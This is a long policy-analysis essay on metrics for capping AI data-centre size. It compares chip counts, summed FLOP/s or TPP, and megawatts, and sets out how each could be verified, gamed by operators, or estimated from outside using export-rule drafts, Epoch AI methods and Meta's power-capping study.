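Chips are discrete, so once the rule defines what counts as one unit, two inspectors who count the same room should get the same number. They don't have to agree on a number format, as they would to measure speed, or on a time of day, as they would to measure power.

Chips are also expensive. At Scher and colleagues' price for 16 H100s, one chip costs roughly $31,000, and the reference facility's chips cost over $3 billion. Registering each chip adds little to that cost, and losing track of a thousand would cost a company about $31 million.

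**Individual chips can be identified.** Manufacturers give them serial numbers, and some chips, including the H100, also hold a private key, a secret number used to verify the chip's identity electronically. Someone can copy a serial number onto another chip, though a registry would show if the same number appeared in two places. The key is harder to copy, but Scher and Thiergart think existing chips would probably not withstand an attack by a capable state.

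Very few companies make accelerators. According to the same report, fewer than 20 plants fabricate cutting-edge AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, that three companies make the high-bandwidth memory accelerators need, and that only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines. A regulator could therefore start each chip's record at the factory, before the chip has a buyer.

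If all four premises hold, a regulator can count new chips and follow them to the buildings where they end up. Chips already sold are harder to track, because there are millions of them and Scher and Thiergart know of no central record. The bigger gap in the argument is that the premises concern only how easily chips can be counted, and not whether the number of chips is the right thing to limit.

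### The largest chip available

The obvious way to get around a cap on the number of accelerators is to replace old chips with faster ones. By Nvidia's figures, replacing every Blackwell with a Rubin multiplies peak speed by 3.5 for training and by five for running models. Chips would get faster anyway, but the cap gives operators an extra reason to buy the faster ones and manufacturers a reason to put more silicon in each package. Operators that prefer many small chips, perhaps because they are cheaper per operation, would reach the limit with far less computing capacity.

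Drafters can respond by listing models and giving each its own limit, say 100,000 Blackwells or 25,000 Rubins. A model that is not on the list would need a ruling before anyone could install it. Separate limits work until a facility has two models in it. An operator with 50,000 Blackwells has used half of its allowance, so it should be able to add 12,500 Rubins. The limits then act as weights, with one Rubin counting as four Blackwells.

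The weights can be made explicit by stating the cap in equivalents of one reference chip. If the facility has n₁ chips of one model, n₂ of another and so on, and each model has a weight w, the rule is

n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … ≤ N

The natural weight is the chip's speed divided by that of the reference chip, w = s / s_ref. Multiplying both sides by s_ref gives

n₁s₁ + n₂s₂ + … ≤ N × s_ref

Weighting each chip by its speed changes the metric from a count to combined FLOP/s. The same applies to a cap in H100-equivalents. Drafters would also have to choose which speed to use. A cap of 100,000 Blackwell-equivalents permits 20,000 Rubins if the weights use speed in running models, but about 28,600 if they use speed in training. Drafters could weight chips by something other than speed, such as memory, but they would need a reason for choosing it. Under any of these rules, inspectors would still count chips,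 then multiply by the weights.

### The US draft of March 2026

In March 2026, US officials were debating export rules whose tiers, according to press reports, were defined by number of chips. Reuters saw a draft, and The Indian Express carried Reuters' fuller account as *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*. The draft was not final, and it set conditions for exporting chips rather than a cap on facility size.

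- Below 1,000 chips, an installation could still need a licence. To be exempt, the exporter would have to monitor the chips and the recipient would have to run software that stops them from joining a larger cluster.
- Foreign firms that wanted up to 100,000 chips would need assurances from their government to the US government.
- Installations of up to 200,000 chips could also require visits from US export control officials.
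- For 200,000 or more, officials were considering a requirement that the foreign country invest in US AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Neither Reuters' account nor its shorter first version of 5 March, in CNA's *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports*, names a chip model. Tom's Hardware's *New Commerce Department AI export rules could be seismic change for CSPs* describes the lowest tier as 1,000 chips or fewer "of Nvidia GB300 or equivalent hardware". It does not attribute the phrase to the draft, so it is unclear whether the draft contained it.

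A threshold of 200,000 GB300-equivalents would be reached with far fewer Rubins than a threshold of 200,000 chips. The GB300 is a Blackwell product, and Nvidia's claim that the CPX rack is 7.5 times as fast as a rack of 72 GB300 GPUs implies about 15 × 10^15 FLOP/s per GPU, against 50 × 10^15 for a Rubin. The first threshold would therefore be about 60,000 Rubins. The second would be 200,000 Rubins, or 100,000 if officials counted each Rubin's two dies separately. "GB300" is also ambiguous, because in Nvidia's racks it is the name of a module that joins an ordinary processor to two GPU packages.

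The accounts also differ on what the totals apply to. Reuters sometimes refers to installations and sometimes to firms or countries. Tom's Hardware refers to shipments to a country and to orders, and describes a single tier between 1,000 and 200,000. If the threshold applied to each order, a buyer could stay under 200,000 by ordering twice. The Commerce Department's remote-access rule avoids at least the first problem because it adds up TPP instead of chips.

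### Checking a count on site

The easiest check is a declared inventory, in which the operator gives the regulator a list of every accelerator with its model, serial number and position in the building. This requires only the operator's cooperation. The list proves nothing by itself, but it commits the operator to a statement that inspectors can test.

A registry lets the regulator check that statement against other people's records. In Scher and Thiergart's version, operators register their chips and where they are kept, and every sale updates the entry. They rate this as highly feasible within a year. The regulator needs records from manufacturers, sellers and owners, but does not have to enter the building. If a manufacturer shipped 130,000 chips to a company that declared 100,000, the regulator knows to ask about the other 30,000.

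Spot inspections require entry to the halls, preferably at short notice, and permission to open servers. Scher and Thiergart propose checking that a random sample of the expected chips is present, which detects chips that have left the building. A size cap also requires a test for unregistered chips, so inspectors must choose random positions on the floor and check whether the chips there are registered. If a share p of the chips on the floor is unregistered, then n random checks all miss them with probability (1 − p)^n. With 30,000 extra chips beside 100,000 registered ones, p is 23%, and 20 checks miss them all about once in 200 inspections. With 1,000 extra chips, inspectors need about 300 checks for a 95% chance of finding one. These odds hold only if the inspectors can enter every room.

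**Tamper-evident seals** reduce repeated counting. Inspectors count the chips in a server once, seal its case, and check only the seal on later visits. The reference facility would need 12,500 seals for its eight-chip servers. Technicians have to open servers to repair them, so the operator would have to log each broken seal and get a new one. A seal shows that somebody opened the case but does not stop them, and Scher and Thiergart note that seals must be combined with enforcement.

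Cameras and controls at the perimeter cover the time between visits. They require the most intrusive access because the equipment stays inside the building permanently and the operator does not control it. Scher and Thiergart point to nuclear weapons treaties as a precedent for such intrusive monitoring. For a size cap, cameras at the loading doors might be enough, because a facility can't exceed the cap without bringing in more chips. Operators would probably accept those more readily than cameras over the racks.

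Scher and Thiergart also consider chips that report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers in known places. Inspectors would not have to enter the facility, but the method depends on the security of each chip's private key, and Scher and Thiergart expect sufficiently secure chips to be at least two years away. They think physical inspection is technically feasible today and that the difficulty is political.

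An inspector with this access should be able to count the accelerators in a hall with far less error than an outside estimate, which might be off by 20% because it is inferred from other things, such as the size of the cooling plant.

### What ownership records can establish

Outsiders have already identified the owners of 15.7 million chips without a registry, or 78% of the 20.2 million that Epoch AI counted. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the other 4.5 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

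Knowing who owns the chips does not reveal where they are. Epoch identified the facilities that house about 3 million chips, only 15% of the total, so at least 12.7 million have a known owner but no identified building. Epoch looked only for facilities big enough to verify from public sources such as permits, company documents and satellite images. A government that can demand records should locate a much larger share, so the 15% figure is weak evidence of what a treaty's inspectors could achieve.

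For a cap of 100,000 chips per site, the ownership figures mainly help to rule companies out. A company that owns 60,000 chips cannot exceed the cap with its own hardware, although it could by hosting other people's servers. A company with a million chips would have the same ownership records whether it had ten lawful sites or one site with 400,000 chips and six with 100,000 each. The figures would be much more useful for a limit on the total number of chips one owner may hold.

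Chips that drop out of the records are hard to recover. Scher and Thiergart warn that lost or stolen accelerators look like other computers from a distance. They think searching for hidden buildings could find sites with more than 50,000 chips, but they would rely on tracking the chips.

### Spares and chips that are switched off

A count, unlike an electricity meter, can include chips that draw no power, so the drafters have to decide whether idle chips count toward the cap.

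Large facilities need spares because chips fail. If spares don't count toward the cap, an operator could claim that the 60,000 crated chips in the earlier example are spares. Counting spares would force an operator at the cap to leave some racks empty or wait for replacements. A reasonable compromise is to count every accelerator inside the boundary and allow a small margin above the cap, for example 2%, or 2,000 chips at a cap of 100,000. Any further spares would have to be kept outside the boundary in registered storage. A failed chip should stay in the registry until the manufacturer confirms its return or an inspector sees it destroyed. Otherwise, operators could report working chips as broken.

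Chips that are installed but switched off are a greater concern than spares because the operator can start them within minutes. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a provision in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty under which hardware stays off and inspectors continuously verify that it does. A size cap could exempt chips kept off this way, but counting them is simpler, since verifying that they stay off would take as much access as monitoring them while they run.

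Upgrades need a rule too, because the operator usually receives the new chips before it removes the old ones. A facility that replaces 100,000 accelerators in batches of 10,000 would hold 110,000 for much of the changeover. The drafters could allow the overlap for a fixed number of weeks, with seals on whichever batch is not in use, or require each old batch to leave before its replacement arrives.

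## Adding up FLOP/s

A cap on combined speed limits the sum of the peak speeds of a facility's accelerators, in FLOP/s. This is the speed-weighted count from the previous section without the reference chip. It avoids the dispute over whether to count dies or packages, because a package with two dies has the combined speed of both, whatever its maker calls it. It also removes the incentive to buy faster chips, since an operator can install fewer of them under the cap.

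The problem with adding up FLOP/s is that a chip's speed depends on how the rule measures it. An H100 performs 495 trillion operations per second by one measure and eight times as many by another.

### Why one chip has several speeds

The number of bits an accelerator uses to store a number is called its precision. A 16-bit format can distinguish up to 65,536 values and an 8-bit format only 256, but neural networks tolerate the rounding well. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less data movement, so a chip can process more of them per second. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Newer chips such as Blackwell and Rubin also have a fast 4-bit mode.

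Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the group estimates data centre capacity, uses an 8-bit number format. To the group's knowledge, most of the largest training runs use 8-bit numbers without sparsity, while a finished model is more likely to run on 4-bit integers. A drafter worried about training could therefore reasonably choose a different format from one worried about huge numbers of running models.

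Sparsity can double the rating again. Dense performance ratings are named after dense matrices, which are tables of numbers where most or all entries are not zero, according to the chipmaker Qualcomm (2025). If many entries are zero, a chip can skip them, because anything times zero is zero. Nvidia's chips can skip half the entries if the developer has set them to zero in a pattern that the hardware expects. Nvidia's data sheets normally quote the doubled speed, such as 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers on the H100. Epoch AI halves that figure.

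The rule also has to define what counts as one operation. The basic step in AI arithmetic is the multiply-accumulate, in which the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total. Manufacturers usually count this as two operations, but a rule that counted it as one would halve every chip's measured speed.

The table applies these conventions to a cap of 10^20 operations per second.

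| How the rule measures speed | One H100, operations per second | H100s permitted |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit, dense, multiply-accumulate counted as one | 495 trillion | 202,000 |
| 16-bit, dense | 989 trillion | 101,000 |
| 16-bit, with sparsity | 1,979 trillion | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, dense | 1,979 trillion | 51,000 |
| 8-bit, with sparsity | 3,958 trillion | 25,000 |

The 2023 executive order did not specify a bit length for its threshold of 10^20 operations per second. Its reference to a "theoretical maximum" arguably points to the last row, though a company would have had reason to argue for a row higher up. Under a cap, the choice of row would decide whether a building with 90,000 H100s was legal. The range gets even wider with 64-bit numbers, which rankings of scientific supercomputers use. An H100 performs only about 34 trillion 64-bit operations per second, so a 64-bit cap of 10^20 would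 permit almost three million H100s.

### Total processing performance

The US export rules deal with most of this by multiplying speed by bit length:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, added up over all its processing units. The factor of two converts each step into two operations. For an H100, this gives

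- at 16 bits: 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824
- at 8 bits: 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

The results differ by 0.05% because of rounding in the data sheet. They nearly agree because a chip's wiring can carry only so many bits per second, so halving the length of each number lets twice as many through, and designers usually build the arithmetic circuits to match. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s is ambiguous because it permits twice as many H100s when measured with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, whereas a cap of 1.6 billion TPP permits about 101,000 either way.

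The logistics company Gomsa (2026) reprints the technical note that has the rules for the remaining choices. If a chip has different TPP values at different bit lengths, the highest one counts. If it can process both sparse and dense matrices, the dense rate counts. In the note's example, a chip can meet a threshold of 4,800 TPP with 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits.

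The Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS, also valued simplicity. One company complained in a comment that only a small group of experts could fully understand the first version of the bureau's chip controls. BIS (2023) disagreed but still rewrote the chip entry "to simplify the calculations required". Inspectors from several countries would have to use a treaty's formula, so a treaty has at least as much reason to keep it to one line.

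TPP doesn't remove every ambiguity. Nvidia lists two 4-bit speeds for Rubin, 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s for training and 50 × 10^15 for running models. The first gives a TPP of 140,000 and the second 200,000, so a cap of 1.6 billion TPP would permit about 11,400 Rubins or 8,000. Someone has to decide which speed is the dense one.

Under a TPP cap, a 4-bit operation also counts as half an 8-bit one. That describes the hardware fairly, but if a model works almost as well at 4 bits, its operator gets nearly twice as many answers from the same TPP. So TPP is a more consistent measure of a chip's capacity than of the value of its results.

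### H100-equivalents

H100-equivalents are easier to picture than TPP, but people define them in at least three ways. Scher and colleagues divide a chip's 16-bit speed by 989 trillion. Epoch AI divides the chip's 8-bit speed, leaving out sparsity, by 1,979 trillion. A third way is to divide the chip's TPP by 15,824. All three definitions give the same answer for a chip whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves. The table compares them for an H100 and two invented chips that don't follow this pattern.

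| Chip | 16-bit definition | 8-bit definition | TPP definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip with half an H100's 16-bit speed and the same 8-bit speed | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Chip that matches the H100 at 16 and 8 bits and is four times as fast at 4 bits as at 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

A cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would permit 200,000 of the second chip under the 16-bit definition but only 100,000 under the others. Manufacturers that design chips mainly for running models have good reasons to build something like the third chip, and only the TPP definition would count its extra speed. A rule that uses H100-equivalents should therefore specify how to calculate them, and the TPP definition is probably the safest.

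### The case for limiting speed

Of the four candidates, FLOP/s is the most directly connected to training. With data and methods held constant, developers who use more computation generally get more capable models. A developer has only a limited number of months to train a model before it is out of date. If utilisation is similar everywhere, the largest run a facility can complete in that time is proportional to its FLOP/s.

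The other metrics have to be converted to computation first. Converting a chip count requires the speed of each chip, and converting megawatts requires the number of operations per second each watt supports. Both figures change as hardware improves. Epoch AI ranks data centres by computing capacity rather than power because it considers capacity more relevant to what AI systems can do, and the largest site by one measure isn't always the largest by the other. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* projects that IT power at a Nebraska site will grow 1.7 times, from 237 MW in September 2026 to 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, while computing capacity will grow 4.5 times, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents.

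This all assumes that utilisation is similar everywhere, which is roughly true for competent training teams. Meta reported 38–43% when it trained Llama 3.1 405B, and the cloud company CoreWeave reports more than 50% on Nvidia's H100 generation. Poorly optimised jobs can have utilisation as low as 10–20%. Two identical facilities could therefore differ by a factor of five in what they deliver, but two well-run ones would probably differ by a factor of less than 1.5, which is smaller than the error from leaving the bit length undefined.

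### Equal FLOP/s, unequal chips

The strongest objection to FLOP/s is that chips can only use their speed if their memory and network links keep them supplied with data. Engineers have a simple formula for the limit that memory sets:

attainable speed = the smaller of peak speed and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

An H100 can read about 3.35 trillion bytes per second from its memory. When it runs a model stored in 8-bit numbers for a single user, it does one multiplication and one addition for each byte it reads. Memory therefore limits it to 6.7 trillion operations per second, or 0.3% of its peak. If a hundred users share each read, the limit rises to 670 trillion, or 34%.

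Some processors avoid the problem by keeping all their memory on the chip itself. Groq's chips move data at about 150 trillion bytes per second, enough for 300 trillion operations per second in the single-user case, or 45 times what the H100's memory allows. But each chip has very little memory, so a large model has to be spread over many of them. A FLOP/s cap would treat the two kinds of chip as equal whenever their peak speeds matched.

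Training is less limited by memory bandwidth than running a model is, because it performs many more operations on each byte it reads. FLOP/s is therefore a better guide to how large a model a facility can train than to how fast it can run one.

The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, but it has 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB and runs large models considerably faster. To account for such differences, US export policy limits memory bandwidth as well as TPP.

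Achieved speed is closer than peak speed to what drafters care about, but it depends on the job, the software and the skill of the engineers. A company could stay under a cap on achieved speed by running a badly written program on inspection day. A software update could also raise a facility's achieved speed by 40%, and the company would then have to remove chips from a building that had been lawful. Peak speed is an upper bound on what the hardware can do, so a facility under a peak cap can't exceed it in practice, provided that the rating is right.

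### Processors that don't fit the formula

TPP assumes that chips work by multiply-accumulate steps, which describes some newer accelerators less well. The RNGD, from the Korean company FuriosaAI, works on tensor contractions, which are larger blocks of calculation than a GPU's matrix multiplications. A tensor contraction still consists of multiplications and additions that can be counted, so some analysts' conclusion that the RNGD's FLOP are a different unit from a GPU's seems too strong to me in this respect. But the chip has to move a different amount of data for each operation, which changes how close it gets to its peak. The RNGD is thus another case in which chips with equal FLOP/s differ in usable speed.

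FLOP/s are harder to count for chips made by the start-up Taalas, which have a particular model built into their circuits and can run little else. A circuit that only ever multiplies by 3 doesn't need a general multiplier, so it is unclear how many "operations" it performs. For a cap on running models, a drafter could count the multiply-accumulate steps that an ordinary accelerator would need to produce the same output in the same time. A cap on training could fairly leave these chips out because they are useless for training a different model, as long as the rule assigns someone to check that they really can't be reprogrammed.

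Unusual accelerators are still a small part of the hardware in use, so under a cap drafted today, regulators could rule on them case by case. If they become common, more of the total FLOP/s would depend on those rulings rather than on the formula.

### Gaming a cap on FLOP/s

The TPP note relies on the speed a manufacturer claims in its brochure. Manufacturers normally want this number to be high, but a FLOP/s cap would give them customers who want it low. Suppose a manufacturer uses software to limit a chip that can do 989 trillion operations per second to a rated 600 trillion. A cap of 10^20 FLOP/s would permit about 167,000 of these chips. If the operators later remove the software limit, the facility can run at 1.65 × 10^20 FLOP/s.

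The rule should therefore define speed by what the silicon can do, and an independent body should test it. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a precedent for exports to China and Macau of chips below 21,000 TPP. Before each shipment leaves the United States, an independent laboratory has to confirm the chips' TPP, memory and interconnect figures by testing a sample it picks from the batch. The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States and no financial interest in the sale.

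Two smaller requirements in the same rule would suit a size cap. Exporters have to explain any change in a chip model's specifications since its launch and state its peak power consumption at maximum TPP. If an exporter reports that a chip has half the speed of an H100 but draws the same 700 watts, the report deserves a closer look.

Leaving a number format out of the definition creates another loophole. Under a cap on 16-bit FLOP/s, a chip with no 16-bit mode counts as zero, even if it performs 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Under TPP it counts as 16,000, slightly more than an H100. TPP has a similar loophole for sparsity. The note counts only dense speed, so a chip that could skip nine zeros out of ten would have the same TPP as one that couldn't skip any. This hardly matters while the biggest training runs are dense, but drafters should expect chipmakers to explore it.

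The remote-access rule adds up TPP only for certain export classes of chip, according to Morrison Foerster, and a size cap that copied this approach would have the same cut-offs. If a cap ignored every chip below 4,800 TPP, an operator could install 330,000 chips with a TPP of 4,799, match the total TPP of the reference facility's 100,000 H100s, and report a total of zero.

Consumer graphics cards are the most familiar example. Nvidia's RTX 4090 performs about 330 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, a third of an H100's speed. Its TPP is about 5,300, so a threshold of 4,800 would include it, though a list of data-centre chips would not. An operator would need about 300,000 of these cards to match the reference facility, and they would draw 135 MW at their rated 450 watts each, against 70 MW for the H100s. Each card also has less memory than an H100 and no fast links to the others.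 Anyone who could buy data-centre chips would prefer those, but the cards could still run many copies of a modest-sized model.

Under a high cap, the rule can count every processor in the facility above a very low floor, say 100 TPP, because an operator would need about 16 million chips just below that floor to match the reference facility. A gaming computer would come nowhere near the cap. Counting this way is more awkward under a limit of 16 H100-equivalents, because 48 RTX 4090s would exceed it, and so could a large internet café.

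### Checking the total

Inspectors calculate a facility's FLOP/s by multiplying the number of chips of each model by that model's speed and adding the results, because they can't observe it from outside the building or read it from a meter inside. They count the chips as described in the previous section and take the speeds from data sheets or laboratory tests. Each model needs testing only once, apart from samples to check that later batches haven't changed. An inspector with full access should get a total about as accurate as the chip count.

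A regulator without access to the halls can use purchase records in the same way, if they include the chip model. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that data centres in Malaysia will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, which would supply much of the data for the calculation. Model names can be misleading, because the GB200 and GB300 are modules with two GPUs each. The GPUs in a GB200 are called B200s, and Epoch AI finds that industry sources reporting "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually mean 50,000 B200s, so counting them as modules would usually double the total.

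The alternative is a supervised benchmark, in which the operator runs a standard job on all its chips while inspectors measure the speed. This can prove that a facility is over the cap but not that it is under. Suppose the facility reaches 4.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Either 91,000 H100s at 50% utilisation or 120,000 at 38% would deliver that speed. Both are normal rates for well-run training, so the result fits both a lawful facility and one that is 20% over the cap. An operator could also leave some of its chips out of the test.

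Better models of utilisation would narrow this gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes a scheme in which inspectors rerun parts of the declared work and use power meters to check that all the declared work adds up to what the chips could have done. The inspectors would have to predict the best utilisation that a given job can reach on a given cluster, which the paper lists among the unsolved research problems. The scheme is meant to catch undeclared work, which is harder than measuring size. But while utilisation remains this hard to predict, a benchmark can only support a chip count, not replace it.

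### How Epoch AI estimates capacity from outside

Epoch AI has the most developed method for estimating a site's FLOP/s without the operator's help. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then look for permits, which often list the backup generators and sometimes include blueprints. They then estimate the FLOP/s in three steps.

- The cooling equipment gives the IT power. The researchers identify the type of cooling in the images, count the units and fans, and apply a model that they fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
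- IT power gives the number of chips. They divide it by the power of one chip, multiplied by an allowance for the rest of the server and the network. For most chips other than Nvidia's, this allowance is 1.74.
- The number of chips gives the computing capacity. They multiply it by the chip's dense 8-bit speed and divide by 1,979 trillion to get H100-equivalents.

For example, 100 MW of IT power would supply about 82,000 chips of 700 watts each with the 1.74 allowance. If each chip is as fast as an H100, the site has 82,000 H100-equivalents. With newer chips that draw the same power and run twice as fast, it has 164,000.

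The images don't show which chips a site uses. Unless the company has disclosed this, as SpaceXAI did for its Colossus sites, the researchers infer the chip model from what the owner was buying at the time, allowing one quarter between sale and installation. They assume Nvidia B200s for a Microsoft site that opened by the second quarter of 2025, and a mix of two TPU generations for a Google site that opened in early 2026.

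The cooling step has worked well where the researchers could test it. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and their model gave 210.5 MW of cooling, almost exactly what a permit implied. Where they had another reference figure, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of it. That range slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because they had tuned the model on the same reference data. A separate analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time.

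The method can also fail badly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognised as impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious outdoor cooling equipment, yet can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium accelerators. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power, but for now the model doesn't work for it.

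Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing capacity to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value 80% of the time for the largest sites, and within a factor of 1.5 for other sites. Suppose the cap is 100,000 H100-equivalents and errors are equally likely in either direction. An estimate of 100,000 for one of the largest sites would mean the true figure is probably between 77,000 and 130,000. Inspectors could be 90% sure of a violation only once their estimate reached 130,000, or 150,000 at one of the other, less well-documented sites.

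A cap would probably make these errors larger. The companies that Epoch AI studies have mostly had no reason to mislead people about their buildings, and some of the best evidence comes from their own statements and permit applications. Under a cap, an operator trying to hide a violation could declare an older chip model and install a faster one with the same power draw, without changing the cooling towers or anything else visible from above.

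## Measuring power in megawatts

Epoch AI's outside estimates start with a facility's power, then convert it to chips and FLOP/s. A cap on power would skip the conversion. Outsiders have a better chance of estimating a facility's power than of counting its chips, because the heat has to leave the building. Drafters would also avoid arguments about number formats, sparsity and dies. But builders, utilities and AI companies use "megawatts" for different quantities, and none of these has a fixed relationship to computing speed.

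### What "megawatts" can refer to

A company that announces a 200 MW data centre could mean any of the following:

- the grid connection, which is the most power the utility has agreed to supply;
- the installed capacity, which is the most that the site's own switchboards, transformers and cooling equipment can handle;
- the facility power at full load, including cooling and electrical losses;
- the IT power, which leaves those out;
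- the average draw over a month or a year.

The choice of power figure can decide whether an ordinary site is legal. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data centre as a 150 MW site. The site has five buildings of four halls each, with three main switchboards per hall, or 60 in total. Meta used to plan for 2.5 MW of computing equipment per switchboard, which gives the 150 MW figure. For this site the planners assumed 2.7 MW, which gives 162 MW. Each switchboard can carry about 3 MW including cooling, which gives about 180 MW. A cap of 160 MW would permit the site on the first figure and forbid it on the other two.

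Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of facility power to IT power. The 96 AI data centres that Epoch AI listed in late November 2026 together had 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a PUE of 1.3. Their average draw is typically 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

PUE varies a lot with climate and cooling design. Epoch AI cites an average of 1.09 for Google's data centres in 2025 and a survey average of 1.44 for data centres of 30 MW or more. Under a cap of 150 MW on facility power, an operator with Google's ratio could run 138 MW of computers, and an operator with the survey ratio only 104 MW. If both used the same type of chip, the first would have about a third more computing capacity. A cap on IT power would treat the two alike, so it is the better definition for a rule about capability. However, IT power is harder to establish from outside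 because the utility's meter measures the whole site.

Even IT power includes a good deal that never becomes useful computation. In Nvidia's breakdown of a representative 100 MW site, cooling and other building overheads take 20 MW, and losses inside the racks take 10 MW. Another 10 MW is unavailable for AI work because of failures, restarts and pauses to save a copy of the model. That leaves 60 MW for AI work.

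### From one H100 to the whole building

The reference facility shows how overheads raise total power. Nvidia rates its own eight-chip H100 server at up to 10.2 kW, or 1,275 W per chip. Epoch AI multiplies server power by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, mainly the network and storage. It then multiplies the result by a peak PUE of 1.2 for the big cloud companies or 1.4 for others.

| Step | What it adds | Per H100 | 100,000 H100s |
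|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | | 700 W | 70 MW |
| Servers | processors, memory, fans, network cards, power supplies | 1,275 W | 128 MW |
| IT power | network switches, storage, other servers | 1,450 W | 145 MW |
| Facility power, PUE 1.2 | cooling and electrical losses | 1,740 W | 174 MW |
| Facility power, PUE 1.4 | the same, with less efficient cooling | 2,030 W | 203 MW |

The facility therefore needs two to three times the power of its accelerators. Koopmanschap and Barten's round figure of 100 MW is much too low.

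Other estimates fall between the two. Scher and Thiergart put 5,000 H100s at about 6 MW, which scales to 120 MW for the reference facility. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Colossus needed about 300 MW for 200,000 chips, or 150 MW per 100,000. Ardestani and colleagues calculate that Meta's 150 MW site could hold 108,000 H100s, or 139 MW per 100,000, though this figure is apparently for IT power.

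Part of the spread comes from the servers' rated maximum, which overstates what they draw. Processors, fans, drives and network cards rarely all peak at once, so Meta budgets 17.7 kW for a rack of 16 H100s, or about 1,100 W per chip. The same steps applied to Meta's figure give 151 to 177 MW for the whole facility. A fair estimate for the reference facility is 150 to 200 MW at full load, and perhaps 90 to 160 MW on average over a year.

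### Converting megawatts into computing speed

To get from power to speed, one multiplies by the efficiency of the hardware:

computing speed = IT power × (speed of one chip ÷ IT power per chip)

The second factor depends on which chips are in the building. The next table uses Epoch AI's figures to show what a cap of 145 MW of IT power, the reference facility's level, would permit at the efficiency of three large sites.

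| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Per MW | Permitted by a 145 MW cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference facility | 145 MW | 100,000 | 690 | 100,000 |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 789 | 114,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,175 | 170,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,237 | 179,000 |

New Carlisle is the largest site in the world by power but only the third largest by computing capacity. Colossus 2 has over a third more capacity with 9% less power. Epoch AI calculated some of these capacities from the power figures, so the ratios partly reflect its assumptions about the chips at each site, but those assumptions are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

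The easiest way to game a power cap is to buy newer chips. An operator who replaced the reference facility's H100s with hardware as efficient as Abilene's would gain almost 80% in speed without using more power. Ardestani and colleagues similarly expect that, for training, 86,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200s would deliver 1.9 times the throughput of 108,000 H100s within the same 150 MW. Operators would make this upgrade even without a cap, because most of them are short of electricity, and each new generation of chips would raise the amount of computing the cap allows.

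A power reading gives an inspector an upper bound on a facility's speed, because no one can get more computing from a megawatt than the best available hardware provides. If a site has 50 MW of IT power and the best hardware provides about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, the site has at most about 62,000 H100-equivalents and complies with a limit of 100,000. At that efficiency, no facility under about 81 MW can exceed the limit.

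Power draw gives no matching lower bound on a site's computing speed. A site that draws 145 MW could hold 179,000 H100-equivalents, 100,000, or none at all if it mines cryptocurrency. It could also hold accelerators that use power on unneeded work. During training, thousands of chips pause at the same time to exchange data, and the swings in demand can damage equipment or disturb the grid. Meta's engineers smooth these swings with a program that runs dummy calculations during the pauses and can draw nearly 800 W per GB200. A meter records this power the same way as power used for real training. Power readings can therefore show that a site complies with a limit on computing speed, but proving a violation takes other evidence.

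### Running chips below their rated power

An operator can also get more computation per watt from its existing chips by slowing them down. A chip needs a higher voltage to run at a higher clock speed, and its power use rises with both the clock speed and the square of the voltage. The last few per cent of speed therefore take the most extra power. If the site's power is fixed, the operator can get more total computation by installing more chips and running each one below its rated speed.

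Ardestani and colleagues at Meta simulated large training runs on GB200s, each drawing at most 1,200 W, and compared total throughput at a site with a fixed power budget.

| Limit per GB200 | Speed of each chip | Throughput of the whole site |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 W | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 W | 95% | 109% |
| 900 W | 88% | 106% |

A chip limited to 1,000 W runs 5% slower and uses 17% less power. If only the chips used power, the site's throughput would rise 14%. It rises 9% because each extra chip also needs its share of processors, network and cooling, which don't become more efficient. At 900 W, the loss of speed starts to outweigh the power saving. The final plan set the limit at 960 W, which allowed 86,000 chips instead of 74,000 and raised throughput by about 11%.

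These are projections from Meta's simulator, made before the hardware arrived. The site ended up with about 83,000 chips because the network switches couldn't connect more. Once it was running, engineers measured spare power and raised each chip's power limit to 1,020 W, which improved performance by 2–3%.

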